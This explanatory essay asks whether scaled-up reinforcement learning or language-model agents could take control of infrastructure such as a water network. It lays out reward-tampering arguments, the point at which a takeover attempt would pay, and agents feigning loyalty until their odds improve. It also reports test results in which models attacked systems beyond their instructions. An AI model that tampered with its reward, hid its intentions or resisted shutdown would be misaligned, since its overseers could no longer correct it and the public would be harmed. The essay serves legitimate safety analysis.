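# Could scaled-up reinforcement learning or language models produce agents able to seize critical infrastructure?

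## What does the question mean, and who raised it?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. This training produced programs that beat the best human Go players, and AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable system trained this way would try to take over whatever supplies and protects its reward, including electricity and communications. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who studies the incentives that training creates, made this claim in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. He said a system that met a handful of conditions would probably escape human control and "take power over our infrastructure", and that human extinction would be a likely by-product.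 He added that he was describing a category of systems and was not predicting whether anyone would build one. A further question is whether more computing power and training could produce such a system from existing methods.

### An agent at a reservoir

Suppose a water company lets software control the pumps of a hilltop reservoir. Every few minutes the software reads the water level, the pressure in the mains and the price of electricity, then switches pumps on or off. Anything that works in this loop to pursue a goal is called an agent. The readings are its observations, and switching the pumps on or off is its action. The engineers express the goal as a number called the reward. They might award one point for every hour in which all households have water at the right pressure, and deduct a little for the electricity used. The agent's policy is the rule that turns readings into pump commands.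 Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

Training sets those numbers. The agent starts by pumping more or less at random, preferably in a simulator. It gains points for filling the reservoir overnight on cheap power and loses them for letting the level sink before breakfast. After each round, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices that preceded high reward more likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of Cohen's research for general readers, compares this to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat.

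In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains that a more sophisticated agent also learns how its past actions led to rewards, then chooses the action it predicts will bring the most reward. This makes it a reward maximiser. A pump controller with well-drilled habits could look identical from the outside for years, but it isn't a reward maximiser, because past reward shaped its habits but reward plays no part in its choices.

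It also matters how far ahead the agent looks. Designers commonly have it maximise a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward an hour from now and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a point due in 24 hours counts for about 0.08 today, so next week hardly registers. With γ at 0.9999 the same point counts for 0.998, and a point due in a year still counts for about 0.42. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not try to seize anything, because the attempt would use up too much of the only stretch of time that counts. For that reason his policy work singles out long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period.

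To build a large language model (LLM), developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in a vast body of human text. They then usually train it further, often with RL, to follow instructions and complete tasks. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because their strength came from imitating people. An LLM becomes an agent once engineers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. At the reservoir, it could read the gauges as text and send text commands to the pumps. Unlike the purpose-built controller, it would also have whatever knowledge its training text provided about passwords, network protocols and water companies.

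The reservoir is part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as electricity, water, communications and transport. The computers and controllers that monitor and run the physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office computers staff use for email and billing. Learning software could plausibly do some of this work. *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, a report from the AI4REALNET research project, sets out use cases and digital training environments for AI agents that would help run such networks under human supervision. Writers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, add that energy, water and transport organisations have strong short-term incentives to keep everything connected, because digital control is cheap and resilience is hard to price before it is needed.

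### What counts as scaling up

Scaling up means putting more into a method without changing the method. Developers can train with more computing power or more data, use a larger network, add more numerous and varied training tasks, or let the finished system do more computation as it works. For the pump agent, this might mean training on a thousand simulated years instead of ten, practicing with droughts and burst mains, and comparing more pumping schedules before each decision.

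Computation during use is easy to overlook. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview spend up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) on attacks against simulated networks. The model's results were still improving at that limit, without any retraining. Training has also become enormous. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* says that training models to solve coding problems lasting several days requires running thousands or tens of thousands of copies of them in parallel.

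A new method, by contrast, changes the rule by which a system learns or chooses. Cohen has designed one for safety. A standard agent with several hypotheses about how the world works averages over them, weighting each by its likelihood. His pessimistic agent judges every action by the worst result that any of the plausible hypotheses predicts. The standard agent would still average even with a hundred times the computing power. Some changes are harder to classify, especially improvements to an LLM's scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools and memory. These improvements are closer to scaling than to a new method, because they change neither the network nor the training rule.

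If scaling up existing methods is enough to produce a dangerous agent, its arrival depends on chips, electricity and money, which people can count; otherwise it depends on an idea that perhaps nobody has had yet. Cohen suggests that regulators use a countable quantity, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as a crude stand-in for capability, and leave developers below some threshold alone. He did not commit to a threshold, offering "10 to the 20 something" and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something", which differ by a factor of roughly ten billion.

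### From a plan to lasting control

Seizing a water system is not a single act. It has at least five stages:

1. Planning an attack, which means picking a target and working out the steps. The product is only text.
2. Entering a network, so that the attacker can run commands on the company's computers.
3. Operating equipment. A pump starts or a valve closes because the attacker told it to.
4. Disrupting a service. Households lose water, or get water they cannot drink.
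5. Holding control against people who are trying to regain it.

Each stage has its own obstacles, so success at one is weak evidence about the next. A plan may rest on a wrong guess about the network. An intruder with an administrator's password for the office computers still has to find the OT, reach it and learn which valve does what. Stopping a pump may not cut off anyone's water, because reservoirs store water and prudent companies keep spare pumps. Even if a town loses water for a night, the water company's engineers can still disconnect the computers and turn the valves by hand. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is evidence about operating simulated equipment, not about disrupting a real town's water supply.

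An attacker also doesn't always need to break in. An agent that the company itself put in charge of the pumps can already operate the equipment.

Holding control comes closest to what researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves that term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes lesser failures, which call for a different kind of response. In *Infinite Potential*, the research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran on a large cyberattack. Many participants thought that if a rogue agent turned out to be the cause, an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the attack had already spread through so many systems.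 The scenario assumed that spread, so the exercise tested how people would respond to it, not whether a real agent could achieve it.

### Ability, a reason to act, and an opportunity

To seize critical infrastructure, an agent would need the ability, a motive and an opportunity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Opportunity gets less attention, but Cohen's argument depends on it. He assumes that some of the actions open to the agent would lead to a takeover. He has also sketched an arrangement meant to make that assumption false, in which the agent sits in a sealed room with one human operator and its reward stops counting before the door opens.

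An ordinary system can meet only one of these conditions. The pump agent controls real equipment from its first day but has no skill at intrusion, while a chatbot may have considerable skill at intrusion without access to any equipment.

They also call for different tests. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence, testers give the model its target, so a success shows ability but not motive. To learn about motive, testers have to set a legitimate task and see whether the model goes beyond it. Assessments published in 2026 were cautious about both ability and motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, judged capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but noted that in certain scenarios systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical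 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on existing tests. It attributed this rating to the immaturity of the tests and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

The motive can also come from a person. CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group with suspected links to Iran, has used GPT models to study programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, according to Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025). The group has also disrupted industrial control systems. Without the model, its members would still have their motive, and governments could still threaten, arrest or bargain with them. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify because a state supplies the purpose and the software makes the choices. Dubber and Lazar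 (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous military cyber-agents create a credible path to catastrophe.

An agent acting for itself would pursue control that no person had asked it to take. Some agents exceeded their instructions in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked out-of-scope software in an AISI simulation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models got into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Exceeding instructions, however, falls short of seeking control for the sake of reward.

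### The hearing of January 2023

Samuel Butler wrote about machines escaping human control in *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing later cited. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published the argument from reward much later, in *AI Magazine* in 2022. On 25 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Cohen and Osborne presented it to the British Parliament as witnesses at the opening session of an inquiry into AI governance. Cohen was then a doctoral candidate at Oxford and Osborne a professor of machine learning there.

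In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Cohen explains the danger with two animals. A dog in training does what its owner likes because that is how it gets treats, until it finds the treat cupboard. A bear in the woods, facing a trainer with a bag of treats, would probably take them by force. The dog can help itself once it has the opportunity, and the bear can because it is strong. Both animals want treats from the start, so the analogy needs an argument that a trained AI system has a comparable appetite.

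Cohen told the MPs that his claim applied to long-term planning agents that learn a model of the world, not to systems that only predict or that imitate people. Infrastructure came up near the end, when Katherine Fletcher observed that present-day AI does not worry about where its energy comes from. Cohen replied that a system would start to be concerned about an electrical failure once it was advanced enough to realise that one would threaten its goals. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just pull the plug. "Today, absolutely," said Cohen, but he argued that something much smarter than people would avoid raising alarms while people could still switch it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic.

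Both witnesses were vague about timing. Cohen defined superhuman AI as AI that does better than people at pretty much any task, and said he had "no idea when it will come". When pressed later, he guessed that it was at least several years away, with a small chance of "something like this" within five years and some chance that it would take another 60. Osborne said AI was then "very far from human-level intelligence". For example, ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which he said almost any child could do. He also warned against reading too much into victories at board games, where the rules are explicit and players can usually see the whole position. Yet he endorsed what Cohen had said, compared humanity's prospects with those of the dodo, and called the bleak scenario realistic.

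Cohen and four co-authors, including Bengio, made the argument again in the journal *Science* in April 2024. A press notice, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), summarises their case that safety tests are unlikely to detect the problem and that governments need new ways to intervene. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk announced for March 2026, Cohen (2026) listed several remedies, including pessimism, short horizons and imitation of people, and conceded that all of them appear to make a system less capable.

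Since the hearing, language models have gone from answering questions to working alone for hours and building some of their own tools. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken administrative control of part of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had their safeguards off, faced no human defenders, had one narrow goal and started from a better position than AISI had intended.

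## Why would a reward-maximising agent try to take control of infrastructure?

AISI's tests measured ability rather than motive. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that an agent would seek control of its own accord. It analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from observation, and finds that the agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward itself or what the reward is meant to indicate. Suppose its trainers send a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to interfere with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Such interference is called reward tampering or, more loosely, wireheading.

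### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

The argument starts from a thought experiment that makes the trainers' job as easy as possible. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that exactly measures how good the world is. The trainers want an agent to increase the number. They point a camera at the box, use software to read the digits, and give the agent the result as its reward.

The interviewers on Hear This Idea asked Cohen why the trainers couldn't tell the agent to make the world better. He replied that nobody had a convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that acts on it, though he didn't call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions fairly well, which weakens his reply, but companies train them to do this partly with RL.

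After some time, two hypotheses fit the agent's record of actions and rewards equally well. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, meaning far from the agent's own computation and near to it.) Their predictions have always matched because nothing has come between the box and the camera. But an agent acting on the box hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one acting on the camera hypothesis would try to control what the camera sees.

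The agent can test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent arranges for a sheet with a 1 on it to cover the camera's view of the box. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The software reads the sheet and the agent receives 1, which rules out the box hypothesis. The experiment had to come out this way because the reward physically travels through the camera.

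The reservoir has the same weak point. Its engineers care whether households have water, but the reward program only receives a reading from a pressure sensor. If an agent once feeds the program a false reading and gets its point while households have no water, it has learned that its reward depends on the reading rather than the water supply.

The trainers could cover the camera themselves during training and press a button to signal that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen answered that the evidence would then fit a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. He left open whether enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

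### The six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne claim this only for sufficiently advanced agents, and only under six assumptions. In close paraphrase, they are:

1. The agent will generate hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on that understanding.
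3. It is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart is cheap according to both of them.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

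Assumptions 1 to 4 get the agent as far as tampering, and the other two take it from there to a takeover.

Cohen uses a series of unfamiliar video games, each played 50 times, to argue that an agent needs good hypotheses. To score well, it has to spend the early rounds working out what earns points. Whether it then tests its ideas depends on how much it could gain. If one of two explanations looks a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards matter, a rational agent won't run an experiment to decide between them. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in RL will probably produce this kind of rationality, though he doesn't consider it inevitable, since he designed his own pessimistic agent without it.

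Of the argument's assumptions, the one about bias varies most in plausibility from one system to another. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than the idea that it gets reward from a computer simulating chess on some planet. Such a program would never consider the second idea, and has no obvious way to test it through its moves. A pump controller that sees only levels and pressures is probably similar. But an agent that administers the water company's computers already needs an accurate picture of sensors, software and networks to do its job, so representing the camera hypothesis adds almost no complexity.

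### From the camera to the power supply

Covering the camera wouldn't bring high reward for long, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The interviewers suggested that the agent might take the easier route of rewriting its own reward in the computer's memory. Cohen said the agent would still predict a shutdown the next day, so the hack would maximise long-run reward only if the agent also stopped people from undoing it.

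The agent would need infrastructure because a computer that nobody can switch off needs a supply of electricity that nobody can cut. Cohen and Hutter add in The Conversation that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would never be finished. On the podcast, Cohen imagined an agent already 99.9999% sure of maximal reward for the next million years, which would still build more defences if they would add another 9 to that figure. People would call this wasteful, but wasted energy doesn't matter to an agent that only counts reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would compete with the agent for every usable joule on Earth and would lose.

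Engineers could subtract the cost of energy from the reward, as they did at the reservoir, but an agent that controlled the reward signal would control that deduction too. Discounting matters more. With γ at 0.9999 an hour, a reward due in ten years counts for less than 0.02 per cent of the same reward now. An asteroid strike in a later century would therefore count for almost nothing, while a shutdown next week would barely be discounted. This makes the case that such an agent would want a secure power supply and network much stronger than the case that it would want all the energy there is.

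### Tampering without an experiment

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) begins with how companies train AI instead of the magic box. A rating from a human, or from a program that stands in for the human, is stored as a number in computer memory. The training procedure reads the number and adjusts the policy. An agent that understood this arrangement could reinterpret each of its past successes as a case of a high value arriving at that memory location. Writing the value there directly would then work for every task, at every step, even when the agent couldn't do the task itself. Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalise from its training.

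Their illustration is a variant of the bear that Cohen described to the MPs, in which a trained cub grows into a grizzly and takes the fish from its trainer's hands. The bear could see that it was able to steal a fish without ever having done so in training. Likewise, this version of the argument does not depend on the sheet of paper. An agent might never tamper while people watched it, and later work out from what it knew of computers and machine learning that tampering would increase its reward.

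Bengio and colleagues hold that a trained agent keeps acting to maximise the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none ever comes. This makes the argument relevant to language models, which ordinarily receive no reward once they are in use. It also adds the assumption that training makes an agent seek reward. If training instils something else, the argument does not apply.

If the agent does want to maximise its reward, the rest of the argument is much the same as before. Operators would stop the tampering if they discovered it, so the agent would have to prevent that. It would also need electricity and replacement parts, and to secure them it might have to control its surroundings, including "much of human society and economic infrastructure". Until it had a workable plan, its best course would be to do its job well and hide its intentions.

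### Which designs have a reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, had already asked what in an agent's design gives it a reason to tamper. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what can affect what. The agent can gain reward by interfering with something only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

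At the reservoir, the agent's pump commands affect the water level, which affects the reward. If the agent can also reach the server that runs the reward program, its commands can affect the reward through that program, and tampering with the program may increase the reward. A causal chain like this is necessary for an incentive to tamper, but not sufficient.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a number, and corrupting the information that goes into it. The sheet of paper over the camera corrupts the information. Overwriting the number in memory counts as tampering with the reward function, because it replaces the function's output.

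Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

reward = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

At each step, the agent's reward is a times the number of diamonds in the delivery area plus b times the number of rocks there. The user wants only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1, but the initial settings are wrong and reward rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Each setting also has its own square, and stepping on it switches that setting between −1 and 1. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both to 1 and then delivering all the diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it receives 3 per step, whereas the correct settings would give it −1.

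A standard agent scores each future moment with whatever reward function will be running at that moment. The remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score the whole imagined future with the function running now, so that changing the function later earns no extra reward. If the agent foresees that its later self would act on a corrected function, it will still protect the one it has, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as if it would always keep its present function, it neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

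Everitt and colleagues conclude that such design principles, combined, can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering however capable the agent becomes. This requires, among other things, that the reward function affect the world only through the agent. Some of their designs still give the agent an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, conceivably by forceful interrogation. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the trained agent pursues the objective its designers wrote down. Even so, their result limits how much of the problem can be blamed on scaling. The second chain of arrows comes from the design of a standard agent, and more computing power makes the agent better at using it.

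### When a takeover attempt pays

A reward maximiser ranks its options by expected return, the average total reward it predicts over the steps that count. With a horizon of H steps, that is

G = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Suppose that an agent which does as it's told earns 0.7 a step. If it tries to take over, it spends 5 steps earning nothing. With probability p it succeeds and earns 1 a step from then on. Otherwise people switch it off and it earns nothing more. Compliance is worth 0.7H and the attempt is worth p(H − 5), so the attempt pays if

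p > 0.7H / (H − 5)

| Steps that count | Compliance earns | A takeover sure to succeed earns | The attempt pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5 | no p is high enough |
| 17 | 11.9 | 12 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 70 | 95 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 995 | 0.704 |

Over 10 steps, an agent earns more reward by obeying than by attempting to take control, even if the attempt is certain to succeed, because preparation uses up half the time. Over 1,000 steps, the preparation time hardly matters. Discounting future reward has the same effect as a short horizon. With unlimited steps and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the attempt would again need an impossible probability of success, p above 1, to earn more than obedience.

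But the threshold never falls below 0.7, the reward per step for complying, however long the horizon. Even a far-sighted agent therefore has no reason to make a hopeless attempt, and one that received 0.99 per step for complying would need to be more than 99% sure of winning.

Whether an attempt is worthwhile for the agent depends largely on the penalty for failure. If people simply put a defeated agent back on the job at a reward of 0.7 a step, then over 1,000 steps any chance of success above about 1.2% would justify an attempt. Cohen's own account depends on that penalty. He expects agents too weak to take over to behave themselves, because people will shut them off if they do anything that looks bad.

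An agent can also obey for a while and attack later. Suppose its chance of success is 0.6 today but will be 0.95 after another 200 steps, perhaps because the company keeps connecting it to more equipment. Its expected reward is 597 if it attacks now, 700 if it always obeys, and about 895 if it obeys for 200 steps and then attacks. During those 200 steps, nobody could tell it from a loyal agent by its behaviour.

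### What a short horizon costs

The simplest remedy is to keep H small. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had a hard time imagining danger from an agent that cared only about the next hour, but he was nervous about extending that limit. He added that an agent told to maximise reward until a timer runs out might stop the timer. If it could do that in an hour and a half, the safe horizon would depend on how long it takes to stop the timer, which is presumably much less time than it takes to take over the world.

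His boxed agent is in a sealed room and can act only by putting text on a screen, which the operator reads and rewards. If sensors detect that information might be leaking out, the episode ends early. After the episode, the operator leaves and tells everyone else what they have learned. The agent may learn from every earlier episode, so its knowledge can build up over years even though it maximises only the current episode's reward. It might still flatter or deceive the operator to get more reward. Cohen calls this "bad, but not a disaster", since the agent would gain nothing from what the operator did after leaving.

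*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which sets out the mathematics behind the design, proves that in the long run the agent does about as well as a human choosing the actions would, or better. More precisely, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward falls short of the human's by more than any fixed margin in only finitely many episodes. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and it assumes that the agent gives the true environment some weight from the start.

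The agent could in principle become very good at its task, but it can't run anything, and its output can only have an effect through what one person understands of it. A short horizon would be a handicap at the reservoir even without the locked room. Filling the tank at three in the morning uses electricity immediately, but the benefit doesn't come until breakfast, so an agent that looks one hour ahead would leave the pumps off. Water companies, and most other customers, will want an agent that plans further ahead.

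### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that RL produces reward maximisers by default. On his account, reward reshapes the network but need not become its goal. When the pump agent earns points for filling the tank overnight, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to that choice, perhaps something like "level low, power cheap, so pump". If that computation didn't involve the points, training doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek them. Such an agent might later discover that a program on a server computes its reward, and still have no goal involving the server.

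Turner also rejects the reply that selecting for high reward must produce agents that aim for reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible.

The interviewers put this objection to Cohen by comparing two ways of getting an obedient dog. A dog trained with treats may well come to want treats. A breeder who picks the best-behaved dog in each litter also ends up with obedient dogs, but those dogs don't know what treats are.

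Cohen returned to the example of unfamiliar video games, where an agent that does well has to watch the score, guess what raises it and act on the guess. He sees only a difference in wording between saying that the agent wants reward and saying that it treats the score as a sign of success. The agent takes some observation as evidence about its goal in both cases, and it can interfere with that observation. For example, a chatbot that cared only about hearing "perfect, that's great" could try to please its user, or it could try to control what the microphone picks up. Cohen also thinks it implausible that a system that wasn't trying to get reward could collect far more of it than any person.

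He considers evolution a slow and rather stupid trainer. It works only through lives people have lived, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough for it to adapt people to them. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations that have never occurred and correct the policy before they arise.

Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that must learn what counts as success while they work, but much less so for a system that receives a written instruction and no reward after training. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings, which may be true but doesn't show that they pursue reward. Turner now accepts that language models already have a concept of reward when RL begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it, although he still doesn't expect reward to become their main aim. Cohen and Turner disagree about what training does to a network, and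 only experiments on trained networks can resolve that.

Training might also favour the goal its designers intended, as Cohen expects it would for the chess program. But an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests that an agent can instead learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward during training. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This result fits Turner's picture quite well. Cohen treats such failures as a lack of open-mindedness, and expects more capable agents to consider that either the coin or reaching the end might earn the reward, and to test both.

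Even an agent with the intended goal might have some reason to seek control. Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays switched on and has power. An agent running water pumps to keep households supplied could resist a shutdown because the shutdown would interrupt the supply. So if Turner's objection is correct, it rules out the desire for reward as a motive for holding on to infrastructure, but not every other motive. The remaining argument is weaker, because resisting a shutdown would conflict with anything else the designers had managed to teach the agent about obeying them.

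### What if it couldn't win?

Assuming that a takeover is probably possible puts the burden of proof on those who doubt it, which seems too generous to the argument. Many schemes that nobody can rule out would still fail, so even if no conceivable argument excludes a takeover, it doesn't follow that one would probably work.

Cohen's interviewers observed that large, well-organised groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world. He agreed that it is very hard, but his claim concerns agents much more capable than the people opposing them, whereas past conquerors faced opponents about as clever as themselves. Physical obstacles to holding a power grid or a water system could still keep the chance of success low, even for a very clever agent.

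He also does not think that people could rely on other advanced AI systems as guards. If the guards also maximise reward, the rogue agent can offer them maximal reward for ever in exchange for keeping quiet, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. Two evenly matched agents would do better to share control than to fight, because a defence against comets, for example, protects both their rewards. This argument holds only if the guards are also motivated by reward. Bengio and colleagues propose a guard called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and would pursue no goals itself. Whether anyone can build one is an open research question.

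In the worked example, an infeasible takeover has a low p, so the agent complies. The agent still has a motive to take over, but that motive is harmless as long as p stays low. People can raise p by connecting certain systems to the agent or by making it more capable.

### Why the authors of the 2024 proposal distrust testing

The agent that waits 200 steps is also a problem for anyone trying to certify agents as safe. Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell discussed this in a 2024 article in *Science*. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains that testers can't find out whether an agent would try to escape human control without risking giving it the opportunity.

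If a test gives an agent a real opportunity to take control and the agent takes it, the test has caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may recognise this and behave well, accepting a reward of 0.7 instead of 1 for a few steps, so a patient agent would pass as well as a safe one. A failed test would still be informative, and the dilemma hardly applies to weak agents, because testers can safely give them a real opportunity. It becomes serious as agents get good enough both to recognise a test and to succeed in taking control outside one.

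The paper argues that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Governments would have to oversee development and set the rules before problems arose. Cohen and Hutter had been more tentative in The Conversation, suggesting that "perhaps" lawmakers could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include humans. They thought that few enough groups were pursuing such systems for persuasion to work. They also warned armies not to expect to be able to direct such an agent, which a weapon requires as well as destructive power.

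A ban of this kind needs a definition of "sufficiently capable" that doesn't rely on the tests its proponents distrust. Controls on resources partly avoid this problem, but they still require a threshold for computing power, and Cohen had not committed himself on where to set it. The proposal is preventive, so the case for it did not depend on a dangerous agent already existing. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, still accepted that AI might lack the intelligence and opportunities to overpower humanity, but thought it dangerous to rely on that remaining true.

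## How far could reinforcement learning go without language models?

Before chatbots, the best-known RL agents learned almost entirely from their own attempts, without human text. They are a useful test of what scaling can do, because anything such an agent knows about passwords or power stations must come from its training environment. Depending on the algorithm, these agents learn how good each action is, which action to take, or what will happen next.

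### Values, policies and models

A value-learning agent estimates how much reward will follow each action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects the estimate it has just acted on. For an action a in a situation s, the correction is

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the old estimate, r is the reward just received, γ is again the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation s′. The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

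Suppose it is three in the morning, the reservoir is low, and the pump agent estimates that switching on the pump is worth 5. It switches on the pump and receives a reward of 0.8 for the hour, which is 1 for keeping up the supply minus 0.2 for electricity. The reservoir is now fuller, and the agent estimates that its best next action is worth 8. With γ at 0.9, this experience suggests that pumping was worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8, which is 3 more than the agent's earlier estimate. If α is 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of the error, and its new estimate is 5.3. Over many nights, these corrections bring the value of having water at breakfast into the agent's estimate for pumping at three.

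DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, used a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, based on the screen of an Atari video game. Policy methods adjust the agent's choices directly, favouring actions that lead to more reward than usual. Many of these methods also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the usual reward.

Other agents look ahead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was given the rules and used them to search through possible moves. A neural network, trained on games the program played against itself, suggested promising moves and evaluated the resulting positions. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, didn't have the rules for its search and instead used a learned model that predicted rewards, good moves and the value of positions. Dreamer, another DeepMind line of work, learns to predict what it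 will observe and then trains its policy on experience simulated from those predictions.

Cohen's argument applies most directly to agents with a learned model of the world, like MuZero and Dreamer, while Turner's objection is most plausible for policy methods. DQN chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most reward, so it is a reward maximiser in a limited sense, but it bases those predictions only on a game screen.

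### What a game supplies

Osborne told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that games are "uniquely suited to AI", partly because developers can easily collect an enormous number of finished games for a program to learn from. A computer game is also a perfect simulator of itself, so an agent can lose a million times without doing any harm. In many games, the agent also gets feedback from a score every few seconds.

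A water company has only one network of pipes, so its engineers can't let an agent burst the mains thousands of times to learn which valves matter. Nobody has written down all the rules by which the company operates, such as who phones whom when the pressure drops. An agent that tried to learn how to seize the network by trial and error would probably get only one trial before people switched it off.

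The number of trials matters because RL has needed so many. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames of each Atari game, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games matched the human benchmark. Most people pick up one of these games within a few minutes. Rainbow was still a great improvement, since the previous record was 70 million frames and the original DQN had not reached the benchmark after 200 million.

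Sample efficiency, the amount an agent learns from a given amount of experience, has improved greatly since then. The 2025 survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* reports that in 2023 the agent BBF achieved superhuman performance on Atari 100K, a test that allows 100,000 actions per game. At the usual four frames per action, that is just under two hours of play, about one forty-fifth of what Rainbow needed. The comparison is rough because Atari 100K has fewer games and researchers average the scores differently. BBF used a wider network, but its designers also reset parts of the network periodically and varied how far ahead it looked as training progressed. A person might practice a video game for two hours, but that much practice on a live power grid would still involve far too many failed attempts.

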